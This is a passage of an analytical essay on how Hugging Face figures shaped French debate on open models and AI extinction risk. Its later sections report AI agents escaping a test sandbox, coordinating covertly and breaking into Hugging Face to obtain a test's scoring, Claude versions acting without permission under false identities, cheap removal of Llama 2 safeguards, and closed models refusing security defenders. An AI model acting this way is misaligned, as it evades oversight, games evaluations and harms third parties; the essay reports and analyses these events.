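Luccioni had left Hugging Face by 13 May 2026, when she and Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly head of AI sustainability at the software company Salesforce, launched Sustainable AI Group in Montréal. Hemmadi (2026), in *This leading researcher wants to make the AI boom more sustainable*, wrote that Luccioni had "recently left". Her statements since then count as a local voice, like Pistilli's statements from Mistral.

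Luccioni now addresses companies that buy AI. Goldman (2026), in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*, reported that she had become more convinced that customers' demand may change the industry more than criticism alone, because suppliers will eventually respond if enough buyers ask about carbon and renewable power. Such demand would give companies a reason to act, which she did not offer in the TED talk when she showed how to measure damage. But it depends on buyers having the information, and she told BetaKit that companies' internal dashboards may count the tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) that a team uses but not the kilowatt-hours.

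Luccioni advises starting with the task and choosing the simplest system that can do it. She told Hemmadi that a company that wants to learn what customers think of its brand from comments on its website can run a small open model on its own hardware, which is nearly free and far more efficient than using a frontier model. Luccioni recommends narrow systems for their cost and energy use, while Pistilli preferred them because people can control them more easily. A buyer who follows Luccioni's advice may therefore end up with the safer system without having thought about safety. Luccioni admitted to Goldman that efficiency may not be enough while total demand keeps growing.

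Luccioni has kept her ties to Québec and France. Hemmadi reported that businesses in France, Canada, the United States and Britain were interested in her firm. Mila, the institute Bengio founded, announced a partnership with the firm the day after its launch (Mila 2026), so she is working with the institute again. BetaKit lists Mila among the organisations the firm was already working with. Luccioni told BetaKit that it would be hard to start such a company in the United States at that moment, and called Canada a safe space for the work.

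The move also gives her a commercial interest in concern about AI's environmental impact, because her firm sells advice on reducing it. That would be a poor reason to reject her measurements, which other researchers can repeat. Extinction did not come up in the launch interviews. When Gamazaychikov spoke of wanting to "de-risk AI", he meant the business risks of a technology whose growth is incompatible with sustainability.

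## The founders and other staff before French-speaking audiences, to mid-2026

Clément Delangue, the chief executive, also speaks for Hugging Face as a business when he talks about AI in public. His best-documented French interview before the summer of 2026 was in 2025, with Monde Numérique, a technology podcast by the journalist Jérôme Colombain. Buteau's *Lessons from Clément Delangue* summarises it in English, along with several of Delangue's American appearances.

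Delangue said on the podcast that control of AI by a handful of private companies was a serious risk and that open models made others less dependent on them. He expected more businesses to train or adapt their own models, often small ones built for a single task. Like Pistilli and Luccioni, he favoured narrow systems, but his reason was that they suit businesses' needs.

He also wanted people to work on present harms such as bias and energy use, while leaving room for research on longer-term risks. His position was milder than the one in Luccioni's TED talk, because he did not treat longer-term research as a distraction from work on present harms. Buteau mentions longer-term risks but not extinction, and doesn't record whether Colombain or Delangue raised them.

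The founders' other well-documented interviews are mostly in English. In the 2023 TIME conversation, the interviewer raised the danger of spreading advanced AI. In POLITICO's *The Hugging Face case for open AI*, Delangue defended open models as safe while Washington was considering new rules, and in spring 2026 he discussed security with Turing Post, an AI newsletter. Thomas Wolf, the chief science officer, presented HuggingChat, an open alternative to ChatGPT, on a World Economic Forum podcast two days after its release in April 2023. Julien Chaumond speaks in public much less than Delangue or Wolf. This list includes nothing from *Les Échos*, *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro*, *L'Express* or French radio, though journalists at these outlets follow the company and have probably interviewed Delangue and Wolf.

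### The argument from concentration of power

Delangue argues that training the strongest models costs so much that few companies can afford it, and that most of those let customers use the models only through the company's servers. These companies can raise the price, change how a model behaves or cut a customer off. He concludes that this concentration is among the biggest dangers of AI, and in TIME he ranked it first. His remedy is open models, which anyone can download, run, study and adapt without asking permission. In *Clement Delangue*, a collection of his interview quotations, he calls them "kind of like a counterforce". His argument had hardly changed by July 2026, when Begeek reported it to French readers.

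The starting point is sound, but the ranking is more open to dispute because it depends on how likely the other dangers are. One possible defence is that extinction is extremely improbable. Delangue seems to think so, since he put the chance near zero in November 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* (2026). Another possible defence is that a few secretive companies racing each other make a catastrophe more likely. Openness would then be a safety measure, but its benefit would have to outweigh the risk that a reckless person gets hold of a dangerous model.

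The remedy is also more limited than it first appears. A bank in Lille that runs an open model on its own machines no longer has to worry about a supplier cutting it off, but like the student in Luccioni's complaint, it can't build the next model. If the developer stops publishing, the bank is left with an ageing version while its competitors rent better ones. Many of the strongest open models now come from Chinese companies, so a French user's independence depends partly on decisions made in Hangzhou or Beijing.

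Delangue told Monde Numérique that openness is a gradient. His colleague Irene Solaiman had described this gradient in a 2023 paper in English, with six levels ranging from a fully closed system, through access over the internet, to downloadable parameters and full openness. Most of what people call open models sit at the downloadable level. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her books needs the list of training data, which developers often keep to themselves, and she can learn very little from the parameters. So Delangue's claim that openness lets outsiders inspect AI is strongest for projects such as BLOOM, which documented its data in detail, and weaker for companies that publish only parameters.

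### Released parameters cannot be recalled

A company can repair a flaw, block a user or switch a model off while it keeps the model on its own servers, but it loses this control over the copies once it publishes the parameters. Safety training doesn't solve the problem, because users can remove it. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues stripped the safeguards from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with a single graphics processor and less than $200. A developer therefore has to ask whether a model is safe in the hands of the worst person who might download it, and whether it will stay safe after years of new tools and techniques.

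This is a serious problem for Delangue's ranking of dangers. Governments have broken up monopolies before, but no government can reverse the release of a file that thousands of people have copied. (Concentrated power can become permanent too, if the companies that hold it grow strong enough to resist regulation, so the contrast isn't absolute.)

One answer, which TIME reported in 2023, is that Hugging Face enforces community standards that keep harmful models from spreading. In June 2022, a month after Pistilli joined, Hugging Face restricted access to a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had uploaded after training it on posts from one of the most abusive boards of the forum 4chan. It then disabled downloads, but people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times. Moderators can probably prevent a good deal of casual misuse by making a harmful model harder to find, but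 they can't retrieve copies from people determined to keep them.

Delangue gave Monde Numérique a better answer when he said that criminals can also misuse closed models for cyberattacks by getting around their restrictions. Buteau notes that this is Delangue's view and not a measured comparison. The important measure is how much harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues called this the marginal risk and found that most existing studies had not established it. Delangue's reply was therefore quite strong for the models of that time.

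It gets weaker as models improve. Releasing a model that can write a convincing scam email does little to help criminals, because they can already write those. But if a model can find unknown flaws in a power grid's software, it matters a lot whether a provider is watching how people use it. Open models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, which gives defenders time to prepare, but only if they learn what the closed models can do and act on it.

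Delangue also argues that access helps defenders. He told the US Congress in 2023 that open models allow outside audits and safety research, and he asked for documentation, risk evaluations and access controls alongside them. In the conversation with Turing Post, he objected to the simple claim that closed models are safer for cybersecurity. The attack on Hugging Face later that July tested his objection. A hospital can use an open model to search its own software for weaknesses without sending the code to an outside company. This benefit has to be weighed against what attackers gain from the same model.

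None of these replies covers a model that could kill a very large number of people if misused just once. For such a model, the access controls Delangue himself requested would presumably mean not publishing the parameters.

The Turing Post conversation also addressed the use of safety as a cover for business interests. Ganascia made a similar, more general accusation in 2017, but the version about open models is easier to check because it concerns particular rules. For example, a costly licence for every powerful model would burden a university or a small company far more than OpenAI, and anyone can look up which companies asked legislators to require one.

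### Wolf on scientific discovery

Wolf, who has a doctorate in physics, was sceptical about what AI could do. Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*, reported his view that current systems were unlikely to make the scientific discoveries that some leading laboratories hoped for. The phrase "yes-men on servers" is a reply to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had predicted "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

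Wolf had set out his reasons in an English essay in March 2025. He recalled being an excellent student and then a rather mediocre researcher, because exams reward known answers while research depends on asking questions nobody has thought to ask. His example was Copernicus, who had to contradict every expert and textbook of his time. Developers train language models to predict plausible text and satisfy users, then test them on questions with settled answers. Wolf expected this training to produce models that resemble very good students and seldom challenge anything.

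As a forecast about discoveries, this was wrong. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859, and a computer has checked every step. The Zoom Tech episode *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, from Monde Numérique, told French listeners that the result had reopened the debate about superintelligence. It also reported LeCun's view that language models will not lead to general intelligence, since today's systems still fail at practical physical tasks children learn naturally.

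Part of Wolf's claim still holds. Bernhard Riemann asked the question, and Alpöge chose to work on it and guided the early approach, so the proof doesn't show that a model would have thought of asking it. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer. But "yes-man" is a poor description of a system that finds an argument experts had missed for more than 160 years, and a long proof requires asking many smaller questions that no textbook contains.

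This matters for extinction risk because I. J. Good argued that machines could design better machines. If AI could only repeat what people already know, that process could never start. Wolf's doubt gave some support to the claim that superintelligence is science fiction, but it now gives much less. Improving an AI system is like proving a theorem in that researchers can often measure whether a change worked, and not every step needs an idea as original as Copernicus's. Thorstad's point that good ideas get harder to find is unaffected, and it is now the better argument for a sceptic to use.

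### Who was following whom in France

French officials had reasons of their own to like openness, and most of them are older than Hugging Face's work on open models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | The prime minister's office encourages ministries to use free software |
| October 2016 | The Digital Republic Act opens public data and tells public bodies to encourage free software |
| March 2018 | Villani proposes open and shared data as part of the answer to dependence on foreign platforms |
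| 2021–22 | French research bodies give BigScience computing time worth about €3 million to train BLOOM |
| 2023 | The data regulator CNIL chooses Hugging Face as one of three companies to receive close legal support |
| June 2024 | CNIL publishes its analysis of open-source AI |
| 2025 | Delangue speaks to Monde Numérique |
| May 2026 | Deputies question Mistral AI about Europe's chances of competing |

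The state therefore had the general idea first. Chaumond had himself worked for the state, at the economy ministry, before he co-founded Hugging Face, according to Sequoia Capital's *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*.

Hugging Face gave officials a practical example of openness applied to AI models. CNIL's *Les pratiques open source en intelligence artificielle* (2024) begins with how developers work. Building an AI system takes many resources, and few organisations control all of them, so developers typically borrow open software. They may, for instance, use Hugging Face's Transformers library to download a model that somebody else has trained. CNIL thus treated the company's tools as part of the field's ordinary equipment, which is evidence of technical influence. It is weaker evidence that the regulator adopted Delangue's political argument, since it would have had to describe the same tools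 whatever it thought of him.

CNIL's job is to protect personal data, which European law gives people a right to have erased in many circumstances. If a model can be made to recite a woman's home address, a company that hosts the model can retrain it or block the answer. A company that has published the parameters can only release a corrected version and ask people to switch. But outside researchers are more likely to discover the leak if they can download the model.

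Officials could also hear about concentrated power from people with no connection to Hugging Face. In *Generative AI*, an interview published by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French government advisory council, Princeton computer scientist Narayanan lists his worries about the technology. The first is that only a few companies will receive the profits, while the users who helped generate the data get nothing.

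Deputies were interested above all in Europe's independence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Isabelle Rauch, who chaired the hearing with Mistral AI on 12 May 2026, called the company an exception because its model was open source and its main competitors were all from outside Europe. She told its representatives that many hopes rested on them. Mistral has, however, kept some of its models closed. Openness and digital sovereignty do not always go together, since a model from Paris can be closed and one from Hangzhou open. Deputies who wanted both had a more obvious champion in Mistral than in Hugging Face, which is legally American.

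Not all French analysts took the case for openness at face value. Pajot (2024), in a study for Ifri, a Paris institute of international relations, examined the stories people tell about AI risk to shape its regulation. These include stories that direct regulators' attention to long-term risks, like the warnings Delangue opposes, and stories that condemn or promote open-source AI in the face of market concentration, like his own argument. Pajot warned that such stories partly control political debate, and that governments are torn between them and their own technological ambitions.

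### The company's interest in the argument

Every business that runs its own model instead of renting one is a possible customer for Hugging Face's paid services. In 2023 the company's shareholders included Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, IBM and Salesforce, according to FW.MEDIA's *HUGGING FACE* (2026). Most of them sell chips or computing time, so they also earn money when more organisations run models, whoever trained them. Florent Daudens, the company's press lead, told the Reuters Institute that the founders had wanted a diverse group of investors so that no single one could control the company.

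This arrangement shows a gap in Delangue's argument, which mainly addresses concentration among companies that make models. An organisation that replaces a rented model with an open one depends less on OpenAI or Anthropic, but it still needs chips, and Nvidia dominates that market. FW.MEDIA calculated that the price Nvidia was reportedly ready to pay was almost 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. It warned that the more a buyer used the platform to favour its own products, the more it risked destroying the neutrality that made the platform valuable.

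Delangue's commercial interest matters more in judging his remedy, open release, than in judging his warning about concentrated power. Alombert, Solomun and Bengio share that worry and have no platform to sell, so a listener can accept it without trusting Delangue. But Bengio rejects open release for the most capable models, so on that point a listener has more reason to look for evidence from people who don't profit from the answer.

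### Daudens and Louapre

Daudens had worked in Québec newsrooms, including Radio-Canada and *Le Devoir*, before he joined Hugging Face. His audience was other journalists, whom he encouraged to try open models for themselves. A reporter who transcribes a confidential interview on her own laptop doesn't have to send the recording to a technology company. Open models can therefore help protect sources, an argument that is probably more persuasive in a newsroom than a theory about market power. It also leaves extinction out of the conversation without anyone having to dismiss it. Daudens may have more influence than his name recognition suggests, because journalists who learn about AI from him then write about it for the public but would rarely have a reason to credit him.

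David Louapre, a physicist who had joined Hugging Face by late 2025, could reach far more people directly through his YouTube channel, Science étonnante, which has more than a million subscribers. His videos on AI mostly explain how the technology works. At Hugging Face, he tried to repeat an experiment in which Anthropic made its model Claude constantly mention the Golden Gate Bridge by strengthening one pattern of activity inside it. Louapre used an open Llama model and the Eiffel Tower instead. Strengthening the pattern too little had little effect, and strengthening it too much produced gibberish. Instructing the model to talk about the tower worked better.

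He published this work in English, but it is a good example of the audits that Delangue promised Congress. Because Meta had published the model's parameters, someone outside the company could test a method for controlling the model and report that the method was less reliable than the famous demonstration suggested. Publishing the parameters also means that Meta can't take them back.

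## The attack of July 2026 and the autumn debate as a test case

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's platform. Stanciuc reports in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (2026) that they took about 17,600 actions against the company's systems. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that the agents broke in to steal the answers to an exercise they had to solve. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded in August that their main aim seemed to be to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

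The attack was awkward for a company whose chief executive played down extinction risk, but it helps in judging the company's influence. It brought Hugging Face to the attention of many people who had never heard of it, and within two months French media were widely debating extinction. If the company was an important source of French scepticism, journalists writing about extinction that autumn should have quoted its staff often. The test is imperfect because reporters tend to ask the victim of an attack about the attack itself and ask other people about the larger questions. Pistilli and Luccioni had also left by then, so almost all of Hugging Face's traceable contribution to the debate in these months comes from Delangue.

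### From a break-in to a debate about extinction

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| By 22 July | OpenAI reveals that its own models were responsible |
| By 27 July | Delangue demands the agents' full records and $100 million of computing power |
| 3 September | Nvidia confirms an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigns from Anthropic and warns of an existential threat |
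| 11 September | Delangue responds on X |
| 14 September | A French diplomatic source announces a likely UN meeting on AI |
| 23 September | Delangue addresses the UN Security Council |
| Early November | Delangue puts the threat to humanity near zero |

The July coverage was dramatic, but it was mainly about computer security. In *Rocambolesque : OpenAI dévoile comment ses propres agents IA ont piraté Hugging Face*, Baba Aissa (2026) wrote on the technology site Numerama that OpenAI's admission made an already dizzying story much more so. A day later, AFP and the radio station RTL reported that experts found the incident frightening. RTL's *Quand l'IA se rebelle* (2026) described an AI as rebelling, behaving like a real hacker and deciding "par elle-même" (by itself) to attack a French start-up. Simondon and Canguilhem had objected to this way of writing about machines decades earlier. RTL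 also called the technology hard to control, a more sober point that doesn't assume the machine has a will.

Delangue soon demanded that OpenAI publish the complete records of what its agents had done and provide $100 million worth of computing power for the community, Bada (2026) reported in *Première cyberattaque menée par un agent autonome*, an article on the technology site Clubic. Anyone who has to defend a computer system could learn from the records, while the computing power would mostly help people who build and run open models, many of whom use Hugging Face.

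Extinction became a major subject only after Coxon's resignation, nearly two months after the attack. The trade-union magazine NVO, in *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), places the return of the extinction theory at the end of the summer. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for *Libération*, Cerf (2026) spoke of a collective hysteria set off by Coxon and said alarm had become the dominant discourse in a few weeks. The attack had not started the extinction debate on its own, but it gave the alarm a recent example.

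Delangue responded to Coxon on X on 11 September. everyeye.it's *Davvero l'IA è un rischio esistenziale?* (2026) presented the post as part of a disagreement with Elon Musk over whether AI is an existential risk. Delangue opened by objecting to asking Coxon, apparently questioning whether a young researcher was the right person to consult. That is a fair question, since working at Anthropic doesn't make someone an expert on the fate of humanity. But it doesn't address Coxon's reasons, and older scientists such as Bengio were giving similar warnings that month.

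### At the Security Council

France held the presidency of the Security Council in September and used it to call a meeting on AI. Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026) linked the plan to growing worry about the most advanced systems. Barrot wrote that he had summoned the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic because of serious accidents that summer. Delangue spoke alongside them. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) listed the planned speakers in order as Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Delangue, with Amodei and Delangue speaking remotely.

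Delangue told the Council that the biggest risk was "asymmetry of powerful AI", which he distinguished from powerful AI itself. According to Stanciuc, he had in mind attackers who are better equipped than defenders, and a handful of companies and countries that leave all the others behind. This extended his older argument about concentrated power, since it now covered attackers as well as monopolists. He drew three lessons from July:

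- Companies should have to disclose incidents and share the full records of what their agents did.
- Defenders need open models, because closed ones had refused to help his team.
- Human-like descriptions of AI and images from science fiction stoke public fear, and fear leads to poor decisions.

Other speakers made similar proposals on incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), and Altman wanted accurate and rapid reporting systems. They differed mainly over who should see the details. Altman spoke of secure channels between governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts, whereas Delangue wanted companies to share complete records. Complete records let outsiders check a company's account, but attackers could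 also learn from them. Giving the records to defenders first and publishing them later would partly address both concerns.

Bengio disagreed with Delangue about what companies should be allowed to build and release. He again named concentrated power as a risk, alongside misuse and loss of control. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that he also called for licensing of the most advanced AI. A licence could stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model's parameters, which conflicts with Delangue's plea for open models.

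Press reports on the meeting differed in emphasis. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) counted Hugging Face among three of the world's leading AI companies, but began with warnings that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control. The French trade site Developpez.com named Anthropic and OpenAI in its headline, but not Hugging Face. Its article, *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, quotes Amodei's view that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole.

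Delangue got much fuller treatment in Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), on a French site linked to the open-source software company Linagora. The article is a clear case of uptake, since it credits him by name and explains his argument in French two days after the speech. It also states his argument more strongly than he did, describing the asymmetry as a monopoly held by a few opaque private conglomerates and saying that makers of closed systems use the threat of existential catastrophe to get free code banned. Ganascia's 2017 book had already claimed that alarm serves companies. Delangue added an account of a real attack, which only his company could give, but most readers of a site for open-source supporters probably agreed with him already.

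### Did closed models fail the defenders?

Delangue's inference from the attack has four steps:

1. His team asked closed frontier models for help, and their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker.
2. An open model helped instead. The team used Nvidia's version of GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.
3. Defenders therefore need open models.
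4. Open models therefore make the world safer.

The opening steps rest on the company's own account, but they are plausible. An analyst trying to understand malicious code may type the same question as a criminal trying to improve it, and a refusal during an attack delays the analyst. Delangue added that open tools are cheaper and better for privacy. The July attack illustrates the privacy point, since a company that sends its security records to an outside AI provider may be sending them to the provider whose agents are attacking it.

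The third step is reasonable, but another remedy would be for providers of closed models to verify security teams in advance and lift the restrictions for them. This would probably work for a bank or a national hospital network. A small charity would be less likely to get approved, and might not learn that approval was possible until the day it needed help, so open models would still be valuable for organisations like that.

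The final step doesn't follow from the others. GLM 5.2 was useful because it did not refuse, but it might not refuse an attacker either. Judging the overall effect would require researchers to compare the attacks that refusals prevent with the defences they delay. The July attack is one example of a delayed defence, but researchers can't infer from it how many attacks refusals have stopped, because criminals who give up don't usually report it.

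Open models would not have prevented the attack either, since the agents belonged to OpenAI and ran on its systems. An earlier warning might have helped. Delangue told the Council that similar incidents had occurred inside leading laboratories months before, and OpenAI later confirmed its agents' role in an incident at RubyGems, a library of software packages. A duty to report such incidents would have given Hugging Face a chance to prepare, and a company can report an incident without publishing any model's parameters. The attack is much better evidence for openness about incidents than for open models. Delangue combined the two in one speech, but a government could adopt the first without the second.

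### Did the agents escape their makers' control?

Barrot drew the opposite lesson, writing that the summer's incidents showed AI models acting outside the framework their designers had planned, which made them a very real threat. He pointed to Anthropic as well as OpenAI, writing that several versions of Anthropic's model Claude had entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities, although they should have had no internet access. He added that it would be naive to assume governments knew of every case.

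Michael I. Jordan, an American pioneer of machine learning who now works full time at Inria in Paris, saw the attack mainly as a sign of bad engineering. When Cerf asked him whether it was only "fear marketing" or raised new issues, he answered both. In his view, OpenAI had run rather stupid experiments by letting agents do anything and encouraging them. He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. People who fear the worst could then present the agents as self-aware machines looking for a way to destroy humans.

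Jordan is right about the last point. METR's finding about the test scores doesn't support the idea that the agents wanted to harm humanity. But Russell's coffee robot doesn't want to harm humanity either, and the agents resemble it quite closely. They had a target and got around an obstacle to it in a way that harmed someone else.

Bad engineering and loss of control can also occur together. An explosion at a chemical plant is just as dangerous to the neighbours when bad design caused it. Jordan's comparison even helps the French campaigners who want developers to prove safety first, because chemical plants became safer partly through binding rules. The incidents at Anthropic make the problem harder to dismiss as one company's carelessness. If two leading developers with large safety teams both made mistakes of this kind, better engineering is clearly needed, but it may not come without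 pressure.

Barrot wrote of a threat to security and did not claim that the incidents made extinction likely. Anyone arguing from the July attack to extinction would also have to show that the system would cause deaths on an enormous scale and that people would be unable to stop it once they noticed. The attack is not direct evidence for either claim. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, investigated it and limited the damage with the help of another AI.

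How much the attack should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how likely it was if AI will eventually escape human control for good, and how likely it was if AI won't. Suppose a reader gives permanent loss of control a 1 per cent chance. She thinks an incident like July's had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now if that hypothesis is true, and a 50 per cent chance if it is false, since careless testing could cause one anyway. The odds then rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which takes her estimate from 1 per cent to just under 2. If she had given such an incident only a 5 per cent chance in a world where AI stays under control, the factor would be 18 and her estimate would rise to about 15 per cent. Someone who shares Jordan's low opinion of the industry's engineering should choose a figure closer to 50 per cent than 5, and so has good reason not to be very alarmed by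 July's attack. Anyone who used to say that developers could easily contain their systems should revise their views much more.

Delangue's and Barrot's inferences can both be partly right. Defenders may need tools that do not refuse their requests, and developers may be losing control of their agents. The main conflict is over whether to publish the parameters of the most capable models. If OpenAI could not keep its agents inside a test, thousands of people who download a comparable model are unlikely to do better on average, and nobody could switch off all the copies. Delangue can answer that thousands of defenders would have the model too. He told the Council that his company now uses the same systems to fix weaknesses in its code before attackers find them.

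That answer is strongest for software, because a company can often fix a program within hours and send the fix to everyone. It is weaker for biological weapons, which Amodei raised at the same meeting. A health service with an equally good model might design a vaccine quickly, but would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of people while the disease spread.

### A threat "near zero"

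In early November, at an event organised by *WIRED* magazine, Delangue made his most direct known statement about extinction. Jornal 24 Horas' *O risco da IA para a humanidade é ‘próximo de zero’* (2026) reports that he considered AI dangerous in some respects but put the threat to humanity near zero, and thought many other things could destroy the world. In earlier interviews he had mostly ranked concentrated power above other dangers, which left unclear how large he thought those other dangers were.

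"Near zero" covers very different risks. One chance in a thousand and one in a billion are both close to zero, but with about eight billion people alive, the first means an expected loss of eight million lives and the second a loss of eight. A government could sensibly ignore the second and spend a good deal of money on the first. Delangue's comparison with other dangers has the same problem. If a pandemic or a nuclear war is more likely, that is a reason to work on those dangers, but it doesn't show how much attention AI deserves.

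At the same event, Delangue wanted the law to treat cyberattacks by autonomous agents as illegal even when the agents had escaped from a test, so that somebody would always be responsible. Hugging Face had nevertheless decided not to take legal action against OpenAI. His demand is consistent with his low estimate of extinction risk, since an attack can deserve punishment without threatening humanity's survival. Such a law would also give developers a reason to contain their agents properly, which would reduce the danger that Bengio fears. As with incident reporting, Delangue's practical proposals were closer to those of the people raising the alarm than his statements about the risk suggest.

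He made the statement at an American magazine's event, and the news reached at least Brazil and China. The statement came at least a month after the main French articles against the alarm, so it can't have prompted them.

### Who made the sceptical case in French

Jordan made the most substantial French contribution in an interview that *Libération* published on 4 October. He called superintelligence a term from science fiction and said that discussing it was harmless as a pastime but very harmful as the dominant discourse. He had objected to the term "artificial intelligence" since 2019. He also thought that Altman and Amodei had a financial reason to talk about catastrophe. Once their companies go public, he said, they can excuse a missed target by telling shareholders that they are busy saving humanity.

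This argument about motives works better against some people than others. Jordan treated Bengio as a partial exception because Bengio takes action on safety. He said that Coxon and other young employees who resign seem to give up money but already have their share options. Even if that is true, Coxon could still have seen something worrying at work.

Jordan disputed the argument itself when he criticized Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio. In Jordan's summary, Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain learns, that engineers can reproduce this in silicon, and that many copies could combine what they learn and so improve exponentially. Jordan found none of these steps credible. The claim about the brain is doubtful, but engineers already copy models exactly and combine what several copies have learned in training, so rejecting every step goes too far.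 Bengio's version doesn't need the claim about the brain, because he is concerned with what machines can do, however they do it.

Jordan, a researcher at a French public institute, also predicted that businesses would turn to Chinese open models that they can run themselves, and that this could leave OpenAI and Anthropic in serious trouble. Delangue had already been telling businesses for years to run their own models.

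NVO, the magazine of the CGT union, had published an article three days earlier, on 1 October. It describes the extinction theory as one that researchers have tirelessly refuted, and as a belief that helps the technology giants steer democratic debate and influence regulation. "Refuted" is too strong, since Ganascia and Thorstad only gave reasons to doubt particular steps in the argument. But the magazine may have brought an old argument to working people who would never open a philosopher's book.

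Euronews' *Les alarmistes face aux partisans* (2026) presents the debate through Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who dismisses such fears. This division into alarmists and enthusiasts leaves little room for people like Alombert or Luccioni, who doubt or set aside the risk of extinction but also dislike much of the AI boom. It also makes Huang, the head of a chipmaker who had by then agreed to buy Hugging Face, the natural spokesman for people who are not alarmed.

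The company's staff seldom featured prominently in a rough count of thirteen French-language items about the attack, the sale or the autumn debate, dated from 22 July to 30 October. Three mention Delangue in the headline or opening paragraphs: the Clubic report on his demands, the Goodtech article on his speech and Barrot's essay. All three present him as a victim or a witness, and none of the openings pairs him with a French or Québécois sceptic as a second expert on extinction. The sample is small, and reporters often quote people further down, so the count probably understates his presence. Still, French journalists had the strongest reason to call him during this period, and the two articles that argued most directly against the alarm led with other people or arguments.

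In Québec, I.A. Café, a podcast from Université Laval's philosophy faculty, discussed the attack again on 15 October, when, as its presenters put it, the dust had settled. In *Épisode 142- Enquête approfondie*, they ask whether the agents had formed a "Borg" collective, named after the hive of linked beings in *Star Trek*, or whether OpenAI simply had a security problem. They planned to compare the media's story with the main reports, and their sources include OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation. They shared Delangue's worry about science-fiction imagery but used the technical evidence to test it.

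The podcast may contrast its two options too sharply. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other communicated on an unauthorised message board, and around 700 joined the attack. This was both a security failure at OpenAI and a case of agents coordinating in a way the company had not planned. Bengio had drawn on this kind of behaviour when he spoke on Québec television in September about swarms that lie. The attack on Hugging Face may therefore have helped his case in Québec more than Delangue's.

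### What the sale did to the company's standing

It is unclear whether Nvidia has completed its purchase of Hugging Face. Goodtech in September and Jornal 24 Horas in November both wrote as though Nvidia already owned the company, but journalists often describe an agreed sale as a finished one. Euronews' *Le rachat de Hugging Face par Nvidia peut-il renforcer la souveraineté IA* (2026) expected the deal to raise serious regulatory concerns in the European Union because of its size and its consequences for digital sovereignty.

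The agreement did not end the French label. Before it, RTL had called the company a French start-up. Afterwards, Barrot still called the platform Franco-American and Goodtech called it European, while *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency, described it as American. These labels probably depended more on where the writers were than on who owned the shares. The company had always been legally American, and its founders and many of its staff were still French after 3 September.

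Hugging Face's independence changed more, because the founders had deliberately spread ownership among many investors and the sale would give Nvidia control. Nvidia promised to keep the platform neutral and open, including for competitors' chips, according to LeMagIT. Outsiders will be able to partly check that promise, for example by watching whether new models still run well on AMD's chips. Until then, Delangue is warning about a gap between a few companies and everyone else while selling his company to one of those few.

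He was already warning about concentrated power in 2023, so the sale doesn't explain his opinions. But it does make his agreement with Huang less informative. Before September, Delangue and Huang could pass for independent critics of alarm about AI. When French readers heard both play down the danger in November, the two were buyer and seller, with a shared interest in more people running AI models. Jordan and the CGT's magazine have no part in the sale, so they are better places to start for a second opinion.

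The French government evidently did not think the sale disqualified Delangue, since it gave him a place at the Security Council less than three weeks after Nvidia confirmed the agreement. He had led the company when the agents attacked it, which made him a valuable witness whoever owned the shares. His government hosts heard his account of the attack, and five weeks later Barrot published an essay that presented the attack as evidence of a real threat.

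## Press studies, citations and opinion surveys

Thirteen articles from one autumn are too few to show how much Hugging Face's researchers and founders have influenced a debate that began years earlier. Larger collections of evidence include software analyses of years of press coverage, citations by officials and journalists, and polls asking the French public directly whether AI could destroy humanity. These provide a good deal of evidence about what the press covered and what people believe, but much less about who persuaded whom.

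### Press coverage before ChatGPT

The main academic work on French and Canadian media coverage of AI is part of an international project called Shaping AI. Ricci, in *Shaping 21st Century AI*, describes the project as a comparison of how disputes about AI begin and appear to close. The partners are the médialab at Sciences Po in Paris, INRS in Québec, the University of Warwick and the Humboldt Institute in Germany. Crépel (2023), in *Analyse des récits médiatiques de l'IA*, lists the project's subjects as media, research, politics and the public.

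The project's research on scientists continues into the ChatGPT years, but its press studies stop in 2021, before Pistilli joined Hugging Face in May 2022 and before ChatGPT made AI a daily news subject. The press studies can describe the debate she entered, but they can't measure what she and her colleagues changed in it.

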